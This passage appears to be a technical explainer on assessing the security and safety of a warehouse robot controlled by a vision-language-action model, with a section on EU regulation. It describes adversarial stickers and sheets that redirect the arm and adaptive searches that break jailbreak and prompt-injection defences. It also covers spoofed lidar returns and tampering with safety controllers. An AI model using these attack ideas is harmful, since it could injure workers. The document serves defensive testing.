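An error rate of one percent may be too high. The robot can do up to 2,880 picks a day, so a sticker left up all day could cause as many as 28 reaches into the wrong bay and still be consistent with the test result. If the maker promised at most one such error in 10,000 picks, the tester would need about 30,000 trials with no errors. At 30 seconds per trial, testing one sticker would take 250 hours.

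The calculation also assumes that the picks are independent. Three hundred picks take only two and a half hours, so a tester can easily break this assumption by doing them all in one afternoon with the same print of the sticker and the same lamps. Suppose the tester uses ten arrangements of lighting and position, with 30 picks in each, and the arrangement entirely determines whether the sticker works. The test then has ten independent trials, not 300, and the upper limit is 26%. Varying the conditions is therefore usually more useful than adding picks under the same ones.

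### An attacker who can choose another sticker

The 1% limit applies only to the sticker that was tested, and an attacker can use a different one. Dividing the trials among several designs doesn't solve this. With 20 stickers and 15 picks each, the limit for any single sticker is 18%, and untested designs still have no limit.

An attacker who selects a sticker design can succeed far more often than random designs do. In an invented example, one design in 1,000 works every time on this robot and the others never work. A tester who tries 300 random designs once each has a 74% chance of seeing no success. The tester then reports a success rate below 1%, which is correct for a randomly chosen design, whose rate is 0.1%. But an attacker with the public weights can try thousands of designs on a home computer and bring the one that looks best. If the model on that computer is similar enough to the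 robot's, the attack succeeds every time.

Engineers who are used to testing for wear and accidents may find testing against an attacker unfamiliar. Dust lands on signs by chance, so a random sample of dusty signs is a fair test of dust. An attacker looks for the sticker that does the most damage, so random stickers are not a fair test. The tester has to search for the worst sticker too, and report how much effort went into the search.

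### A defence that fell from 2% to 96%

The best-documented example of the difference comes from language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. One defence, MetaSecAlign, trains a model to withstand instructions planted in the data it reads. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, had a reported success rate of 2% against it. On the same kind of task, a search that proposed new wordings, scored the results and refined the most promising ones succeeded 96% of the time.

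MetaSecAlign's result was typical. Attack success rates against two defences that rely on careful prompting rose from as little as 1% to above 95%. Most of the 12 defences ended above 90%, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero. One detector did somewhat better, at 71%. Against another defence, the search reached 76% without details of how the defence worked and 95% with them.

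The search can refine its wording over several attempts at each task, so 96% isn't the probability that a stranger's first attempt would work. The researchers also allowed the attacker a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how much computing that would require. Someone who has to stand in a warehouse aisle and wait 30 seconds for each response is in a much worse position, but that protection depends on the robot being slow. It disappears if the attacker can run the model and the defence at home.

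In a competition to break the defences, more than 500 participants together succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while automated search succeeded in 69%. The warehouse company could run a similar competition on a small scale by offering its staff a prize for the first harmless object that sends the arm to the wrong bay.

Adaptive tests of defences for cameras have had mixed results. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that attackers who knew the defence easily bypassed one called SAC, while another, PAD, remained robust. PAD relies on a large and complex model, which makes it hard to calculate the gradients that attackers use to design a patch. It may therefore stop only attackers who need gradients, so before trusting the result, a tester should also try patches designed by trial and error, which doesn't require them.

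*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) tests a defence for robots that compares what the camera shows of the arm with what the joint sensors report. An attacker trying to evade it would want a patch that leaves the model's view of the arm intact. As the researchers imposed this constraint more strictly on their own patches against OpenVLA, the patches did less harm, until they did about as much as random noise. An attack with full knowledge of the detector also had difficulty. This test is better than most because it includes a noise baseline and two adaptive attacks. However, it covers only one LIBERO suite, and the researchers who designed the defence also carried out the attacks.

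### Recognising a poor test

A reviewer should first establish what access the attacker has. Many published attack success rates come from white-box experiments. These are the right way to look for weaknesses, and a defence that survives them has passed a hard test. However, a report should not present the white-box rate as the chance that a visitor will succeed. It is also a mistake to give the tester less access than the real attacker would have, for instance by withholding weights that anyone can download.

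Misread images don't always lead to wrong movements, so the reviewer should look for the number of separate runs that ended in the harmful outcome.

Baselines are often missing in both directions. Without a clean run, nobody can tell an attack from a clumsy robot. Without ordinary tasks, a useless defence can look perfect. Li, Zhao and colleagues tried a protective text in front of each instruction, and it cut the success of their backdoor from 75% to 0%. It also cut the robot's success at normal tasks to 0%. *RoboJailBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on robots controlled by AI models, guards against this by reporting security and usefulness together. One way to combine them is the harmonic mean of the share of attacks stopped, $s$, and the share of normal tasks completed, $u$:

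$$H=\frac{2su}{s+u}$$

For the protective text, $s=1$ and $u=0$, so $H=0$, whereas an ordinary average would have given a respectable-looking 0.5.

Another warning sign is a defence tested only against the attacks its designers used to build it. The reviewer can check whether the report states what the attacker knew about the defence and describes an attack that the designers developed after the defence was finished. Vassilev and colleagues want researchers to try to break the defences they propose, but admit that this takes a lot of time and that many evaluations are less rigorous as a result. If the report describes no such attempt, the reviewer can fairly enter "not tested adaptively" in the register.

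Automatic scoring is also worth checking. Nasr and colleagues warn that a trained model used to judge whether an attack succeeded can itself be misled, so they checked their successful attacks by hand. A physical sensor, such as a light barrier across bay 13, is harder to mislead.

A usable entry in the register's evidence column reads something like this: "No wrong-bay reaches in 300 picks with one sticker design, public weights only, ten lighting and position arrangements, model version 4.2; random sheet 0 in 300; no adaptive attack yet." The lack of an adaptive attack test matters most to whoever decides whether anyone may work beside the arm.

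## Combining the security assessment with the safety assessment

The company's safety engineer, who has been assessing the same robot separately, normally makes that decision. The safety file covers worn brakes, broken cables and workers who step into the aisle without looking, while the threat register covers stickers, false laser returns and stolen accounts. Both list ways for the arm to hit the worker in bay 13, but the two people who wrote them may never have discussed them with each other.

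### Three fields that study the same robot

Specialists in cybersecurity, functional safety and AI safety can all contribute to a combined assessment. Functional safety and AI safety have similar names, but the two fields developed separately and their specialists trust different kinds of evidence.

| | AI safety | Functional safety | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm studied | Harm that an AI system causes through its own behaviour, from a bad answer to a catastrophe | Injury and damage from machines that malfunction | Loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability |
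| Cause assumed | Wrong goals, unfamiliar conditions, gaps in training | Worn or broken parts, design mistakes, predictable human error | Someone who acts on purpose |
| Typical methods | Training on human preferences, stress tests, human oversight | Hazard analysis, fault trees, protective stops | Threat modelling, penetration tests, cryptography |
| Evidence accepted | Behaviour in evaluations | Measured failure rates, records of a rigorous design process | Failed attempts to break in, and sometimes a proof |

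In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) separate safety from security by intent. They define a safe AI system as one that avoids unintended harmful outcomes, and a secure one as one that withstands intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. They acknowledge that usage varies. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, for instance, counts malicious use as a safety problem.

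A message from Alice to Bob illustrates the difference between guarding against accidental errors and guarding against deliberate changes. To catch errors caused by a noisy line, Alice adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation and compares the results. A common 32-bit checksum misses only about one random corruption in 4.3 billion. But an attacker who changes the message can calculate a new checksum to match, and Bob won't notice the change. To detect deliberate changes, Alice needs a message authentication code, which nobody can calculate without a secret key.

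Khlaaf distinguishes safety from security by the direction of harm. Safety keeps a system from harming its surroundings, and security keeps the surroundings, often an adversary, from harming the system. Robotics researchers use both this distinction and one based on intent. The *Robot Hacking Manual (RHM)* (2022) describes the distinction by intent as the common one but adopts the one by direction. The thesis *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) also defines the terms by direction, and treats security as part of safety.

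### Cases that cross the line

Neither definition sorts the warehouse's cases neatly.

| Case | By intent | By direction |
|---|---|---|
| A visitor hangs a patterned sheet, and the arm hits a worker | Security | Both: the sheet disturbs the robot, and the robot hurts someone |
| A manager hangs a poster that happens to confuse the model | Safety | Both, for the same reason |
| The arm grips a carton too loosely and drops it on a foot | Safety | Safety |
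| A worker tapes over the scanner to finish the shift sooner | Unclear: a deliberate act, but no wish to harm | Both |
| A supplier's false label misleads an honest worker | Security, though the person giving the command means no harm | Both |

The worker who tapes over the scanner lens is the hardest case to classify when intent separates safety from security. Safety engineers have treated this behaviour as foreseeable misuse for decades, because staff do bypass guards that slow them down. A security analyst would call the same worker an insider who disabled a protective device. If each assumes the other will handle the case, nobody will install a scanner that detects a covered lens.

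The company also can't observe intent when the arm moves. The sheet and the poster may look alike, and the company may never find out why either was there, so its protection has to work in both cases. Dividing by direction avoids this problem, but it puts nearly every injury with an outside cause into both fields, so it does little to decide who should work on what.

Intent still matters when estimating probabilities. The checksum's one-in-4.3-billion chance of missing an error applies only to random noise. It doesn't predict how often an attacker will succeed, because an attacker can choose a change that the checksum misses. The assessor should therefore record whether each cause is accidental or deliberate, and use that entry to choose the method of analysis, but not to decide whether anyone has to handle the case.

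### Why a list of threats cannot replace a hazard analysis

Khlaaf objects to AI developers using threat modelling from cybersecurity to find out what harm their systems might do. She defines a hazard as a condition that can result in harm, and a risk as the probability and severity of that hazard. A list of threats instead covers what could happen to the system. It leaves out the injuries a robot can cause when there is no attacker and it does exactly what its maker specified.

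In her example, an automated car is required to move into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if that would force other road users to brake, accelerate or corner harder than 2 metres per second squared. A car could meet the first requirement on every journey and still break the second. Similarly, the warehouse robot could meet the requirement "fetch the carton from bay 12" every time and still break the safety requirement "never move the arm fast while someone is within reach".

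This also applies to AI safety when people define it as making a system do what its operators want. Khlaaf argues that people still need to look for harm when a specification is well intended, because the system may cause harm by doing what they intended.

People can count as assets in a threat model, because NIST's broad definition of an asset includes anything of value. Listing the worker's hand as something to protect improves the threat model, but the model still covers only injuries that somebody causes on purpose, so it leaves out the loosely gripped carton.

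Making the security assessment part of the safety assessment works better than the reverse. Khlaaf treats a threat as one kind of hazard, so threat modelling can be one step within a wider safety assessment. This approach, called security-informed safety, depends on the safety team including malicious causes, and many don't. Zhu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the rules for robot safety were very strict but did not yet require security measures, although attackers could reach many safety functions remotely.

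### One movement that three teams leave to each other

Suppose a visitor hangs a patterned sheet beside bay 12. The pattern causes the VLA model to miscalculate the carton's position, and the arm sweeps sideways into the worker at bay 13. Three teams assessed this robot before it went into service, and each had a defensible reason to leave this movement out of its assessment.

| Team | What it examined | Why it left this movement out |
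|---|---|---|
| Functional safety | Faults in motors, brakes, cables and the scanner | No part fails, and the team's scope excluded sabotage |
| Cybersecurity | Accounts, radios, updates and service ports | The visitor gains no access and alters no file |
| Model development | Task success in simulation and on a test arm | A missed carton counts as one failed task, and the surroundings are the customer's responsibility |

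The safety team's omission has a technical cause as well as an organisational one. In a common method, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers go through a machine part by part and work out what happens if each one fails. FMEA suits parts that fail at random and at a measurable rate, such as a relay that sticks once in so many million operations. Khlaaf points out that software fails systematically instead, meaning that the same conditions produce the same failure until someone changes the design. A VLA model that misreads a certain sheet has no failure rate like a relay's, because how often it fails depends on how often somebody shows it that sheet.

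Functional safety has methods for systematic failures. Engineers assign each protective function a safety integrity level, a target for the probability that the function fails when needed. For software, they try to meet higher levels through more rigorous development. But a trained model's behaviour depends on what it learned as well as on its design, so even a flawless development record is weak evidence of where the arm will go.

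To close the gap, the security team could ask about harmful effects as well as access, and the model developers could count entries into a neighbouring bay separately from missed cartons. A simpler option is to make one named person responsible for the movement itself. That person can ask all three teams what might cause it, and no team can settle the question by showing that its own part worked.

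### Two sensors and one attacker

Safety engineers often protect against a failed sensor by adding another. If sensor A misses a person once in 10,000 approaches and so does sensor B, the chance that both miss the same person is

$$P(A \cap B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$$

where $P(B \mid A)$ is the probability that B fails given that A has failed. If the failures are independent, A's failure makes no difference to B, and the result is

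$$10^{-4}\times 10^{-4} = 10^{-8}$$

or one in 100 million. An attacker who can deceive both sensors makes $P(B \mid A)$ equal to 1 whenever they act. Suppose, purely for illustration, that such an attacker is present on one approach in 100,000. Then

$$P(A \cap B)\approx 10^{-5} + 10^{-8} \approx 10^{-5}$$

which is about a thousand times higher than the accidental figure. Adding a third sensor that the same trick deceives would cut the accidental part to one in a trillion and leave the total practically unchanged.

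Even the figure of one in 100,000 is misleading, because attacks don't happen at a steady rate. There may be none for five years, then one on every approach for an afternoon after somebody posts a video of the trick. The assessor can't measure this frequency in advance and shouldn't invent one for the safety file.

Engineers have long known that independence is an optimistic assumption. Heat, dust or a shared power supply can disable two sensors together, so they commonly add a factor $\beta$, the share of failures that affect both:

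$$P(A \cap B)\approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

With $p=10^{-4}$ and $\beta$ at 2%, the probability that both sensors fail is about 2 in a million, 200 times what it would be if failures were independent. This correction is useful for accidents, but engineers estimate $\beta$ from experience with heat, dust and wiring. That experience doesn't include an attacker who studies both sensors and chooses when to attack.

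An attacker may be able to disable a robot's safety functions without deceiving any sensor. On the MiR-100, replacing one program in the safety controller could disable both the laser scanners and the emergency stop. A second pair of scanners would not have helped, because their signals would have gone to the same controller.

A second sensor is still worth having if deceiving it requires different access. A device that emits false laser returns can work from across the aisle, but it has no effect on a padded bumper that cuts the power when it touches a leg. To tamper with the bumper as well, the attacker would need tools and time alone with the robot. The assessor can describe this without a probability by recording the least access needed to defeat every layer at once. A robot that only a technician with an hour and a key could defeat is much better protected than one that a visitor could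 defeat with one device.

### Starting from the harmful movement

A joint assessment can begin with the robot actions that would hurt someone, whereas the threat register began with the ways an attacker could get in. The safety engineer and the security assessor stand beside the robot and list what its arm, wheels and load could do to a person. For each action, they then write down accidental causes from the safety file and deliberate causes from the threat register.

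| Harmful action | Accidental causes | Deliberate causes | Limit outside the VLA model | What could defeat the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm strikes someone beside the rack | Torn sign, poor light, ordinary model error | Patterned sheet, false label, backdoor, intruder on the main computer | A separate safety controller stops the arm when a person is near | Interference with the sensor; access to that controller |
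| Wheels drive into someone | Wrong position estimate, software fault | False returns to the lidar, commands sent straight to the drives | Existing safety scanner stops the wheels | Interference with the scanner, or tape over it |
| Arm drops a heavy carton | Weak grip, power cut | Backdoor, commands to the gripper | Gripper that stays closed without power; weight limit | Sabotage of the gripper |
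| Arm traps someone against the rack | Model error, late action chunk | Delaying input, frozen arm | Force limit in the drives; a release that works by hand | Altered drive settings |

The same limit covers both the accidental and deliberate causes in each row, which saves money. The company can pay for an arm stop without first deciding whether a sheet is more likely than a torn sign. A register sorted by attack would have spread the first row's causes over half a dozen entries, each with its own partial defence.

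Assessors usually rank such rows by multiplying severity by probability. That works for the torn sign, because the warehouse can count torn signs. For the deliberate causes, they could use a simple rule instead: if a person with no more access than a visitor could cause a serious injury, the action needs a limit outside the learned component, however rare such visitors seem. This rule ignores the cost of the limit, which would be excessive for a harmless nuisance but is reasonable for a broken wrist, because an arm stop costs little compared with the injury.

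A limit counts as independent only if it shares nothing with the part it is supposed to restrain. The check on the arm's target bay isn't independent, because it runs on the main computer and uses the robot's position estimate. The check is still worth having, but it shouldn't be treated in the safety file as the worker's only protection.

### What the scanner prevents and what the arm can still do

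The scanner is currently the robot's only independent protection, and it stops only the wheels. Many mobile robots carry their scanner near the floor, where it detects legs in a single horizontal plane. If the warehouse robot's scanner is mounted this way, it also won't detect a colleague who reaches through the rack from the next aisle.

The obvious improvement is to connect the scanner to a safety controller that also stops the arm. The arm needs time to stop, so the controller has to act while the person is still some distance away. Robot safety engineers calculate that distance roughly as

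$$S = v_h(t_r+t_s) + v_r t_r + b + C$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's walking speed, usually taken as 1.6 metres per second, $t_r$ is the time the system needs to react, and $t_s$ is the time the arm needs to stop. The arm moves towards the person at speed $v_r$ until it starts braking and then travels a braking distance $b$. The margin $C$ allows for an outstretched hand and measurement errors.

With invented but plausible values of 0.1 seconds to react, 0.3 seconds to stop, an arm speed of half a metre per second and a margin of 20 centimetres, the distance is

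$$S = 0.64 + 0.05 + 0.075 + 0.20 \approx 0.97 \text{ metres}$$

If the bays are a metre wide, a worker at bay 13 is about a metre from an arm at bay 12, so the arm would have to stop almost every time someone restocked the next bay. The fleet server could avoid many of these stops by sending the robot to another rack first, but the worker's protection must not depend on the server doing so.

Slowing the arm barely shortens this distance, because most of it comes from the person's walking. It does make a collision less severe. The energy of a moving mass $m$ at speed $v$ is

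$$E=\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$$

so an arm and carton weighing 10 kg together carry 1.25 joules at half a metre per second and 11.25 joules at three times that speed. This is why the speed limit belongs in the drives or a separate safety controller. An intruder who removed a limit from the main computer's software and tripled the speed would make the arm hit with nine times the energy.

Steel mechanical stops could also keep the arm from turning far enough to reach the neighbouring bay, and neither a network message nor a patterned sheet could move them. However, the robot would have to change position for jobs that a freer arm could do from one place. The company has to weigh a few lost seconds per pick against a limit that stays in place whatever happens to the software.

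### When a protection helps the attacker

Some safety measures make attacks easier. Anyone can press an emergency stop, including someone who only wants to disrupt the warehouse. If the stop is wireless, the robot should halt whenever it loses the signal, so a person with a radio jammer can halt the whole fleet.

The button, like the spoken "stop", must work for everyone. The company can instead restrict restarting to an authorised person who has checked the aisle. An attacker can still waste time by stopping the robot, but cannot use the stop to cause a sudden movement.

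A robot's stop function also needs stronger protection against being disabled than against being triggered falsely. A false stop usually just interrupts work, but someone could lose a limb if the stop is disabled. Lin and colleagues compare emergency shutdowns to a building's fire suppression system, which needs protection from tampering because everyone relies on it. On the warehouse robot, the strictest access rules should therefore apply to the safety controller's settings, which ideally can't be reached from the network.

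False stops can also cause harm. A stop that cuts power to the arm must leave the brakes on and the gripper closed, or the carton falls. Someone pinned against the rack stays pinned, so rescuers need a way to move the arm by hand. If a prankster triggers 20 stops in a shift, staff may disable the protection themselves by wedging something into the button or taping over the scanner. The site manager should treat a cluster of unexplained stops as a possible attack and investigate it before staff do this.

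Updates create another conflict. A security team wants to install a fix the day it appears, while a safety team wants to keep the exact version it tested. Zhu and colleagues add that industrial robots rarely get regular updates because owners want them to run without interruption. Separating the safety controller from the main computer eases the problem. The IT department can then patch the Wi-Fi software without anyone having to retest the arm stop, provided the patch can't affect the controller.

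The conflict can arise inside the model too. Lin and colleagues warn that aggressive adversarial training may make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. A warehouse robot trained to ignore patterned sheets might drop more cartons when there is no attack, and the worker is just as close then. The two teams should therefore judge a retrained model by its total harmful movements, with and without an attack.

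### How standards and EU law divide the work

Five texts cover parts of this assessment for a robot sold in the European Union. Two are international standards that companies mostly adopt voluntarily or by contract, and three are laws.

| Text | What it covers | Main duties fall on | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Safety of industrial robots and their installation | Robot makers and integrators | In force as a standard |
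| IEC 62443 | Security of industrial control systems | Suppliers, integrators and operators | In force, as a series of parts |
| Machinery Regulation | Safety of machines, including against tampering | Manufacturers | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Security of connected products | Manufacturers, importers and distributors | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; the rest from 11 December 2027 |
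| AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI | Providers of AI systems | No longer applies directly to machinery; matching rules due by 2 August 2028 |

ISO 10218 has one part for the robot and another for the installation around it. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements, but only where security affects the robot's safety. A warehouse robot's wheeled base probably also has to meet a separate standard for driverless trucks. IEC 62443 divides a network into zones with controlled connections between them, and grades protection by the skill and resources of the attacker it should withstand. An integrator could use it to put the safety controller in its own zone. Neither ISO 10218 nor IEC 62443 offers an established test for whether a patterned sheet can redirect a robot's arm.

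The Machinery Regulation comes closest to a joint assessment. Innovation Post's *La sicurezza non si improvvisa*, from the Italian trade press, describes protection against cyberattack as the Regulation's most significant change, because it is now a safety requirement for machines. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could lead to a hazardous situation. A patterned sheet could fall under that wording, since researchers have publicly shown what such sheets do, but the question is open. The harmonised standards that would help manufacturers decide are late. Innovation Post notes that manufacturers must meet the requirements even without them.

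Industry tried to delay the cybersecurity provisions. CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) warned that companies might interpret some requirements differently, because the requirements have to fit with other new laws. According to IBF Solutions, trade unions objected that the dangers of remote access had been known since the 2006 directive, and that companies which had done nothing so far wouldn't act if given more time. Innovation Post still gives January 2027 as the starting date. Some older guides say 14 January, but an IBF Solutions article explains that an official correction moved it to 20 January.

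TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* points out that there is no period in which manufacturers may choose between the old directive and the new Regulation. A robot that reaches the market on 19 January therefore falls under the directive, while an identical one that reaches it a day later falls under the Regulation. The warehouse company should ask which law its robot's declaration of conformity refers to.

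### What the AI omnibus changed

Article 15 of the AI Act is the only provision in these laws that names the attacks on learned components. It calls for measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. Article 15 was due to apply to high-risk AI in machinery, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, moved machinery to a list of products that are exempt from most of the Act, including Article 15.

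The requirements are supposed to return through the Machinery Regulation, to which the Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI that reflect the AI Act's own. These must apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers in principle won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act. But for about a year and a half after January 2027, the Machinery Regulation's general wording on malicious attempts will apply, without a list of attacks on trained models.

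It is also uncertain whether the warehouse robot's VLA model would count as high-risk. Either the model would have to be a safety component, or the robot as a whole would have to qualify. The omnibus excludes AI used solely for automation or convenience from the definition of a safety component, and the maker can argue that its model only fetches cartons. But under the EU's rules, AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component. The robot's model seems to meet that description, because an error could make the arm strike a worker. The maker would have a better argument against this if an independent limit reliably stopped the arm first. The high-risk classification also applies only if the product needs an assessment by an outside body, and many machines don't.

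The Cyber Resilience Act applies because the robot connects to a network, whether or not its AI is high-risk. Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance* lists a duty to check third-party components, which ought to include open weights downloaded from a publisher. The harmonised standards for this law were also unavailable in October 2026. High-risk AI outside machinery can meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, if the manufacturer shows that this achieves the level of protection Article 15 requires.

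Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, including flaws in products sold earlier. ITPro's *Cyber Resilience Act* gives the deadlines as 24 hours for a first warning and 72 hours for a fuller report, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act* adds that a flaw found through good-faith research doesn't trigger the duty. The maker should decide in advance whether a weakness in a trained model counts as a reportable flaw, because it would have just a day to do so if a stranger used a patterned sheet to make the arm hit someone.

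If the company buys the robot in 2027, it can't wait for the law to add the missing requirements. It can write them into the purchase contract, starting with a test against printed sheets and an arm stop that doesn't depend on the VLA model. It should also have the maker connect the scanner to the arm, because under the Machinery Regulation a company that substantially modifies a machine can take on the manufacturer's legal duties.
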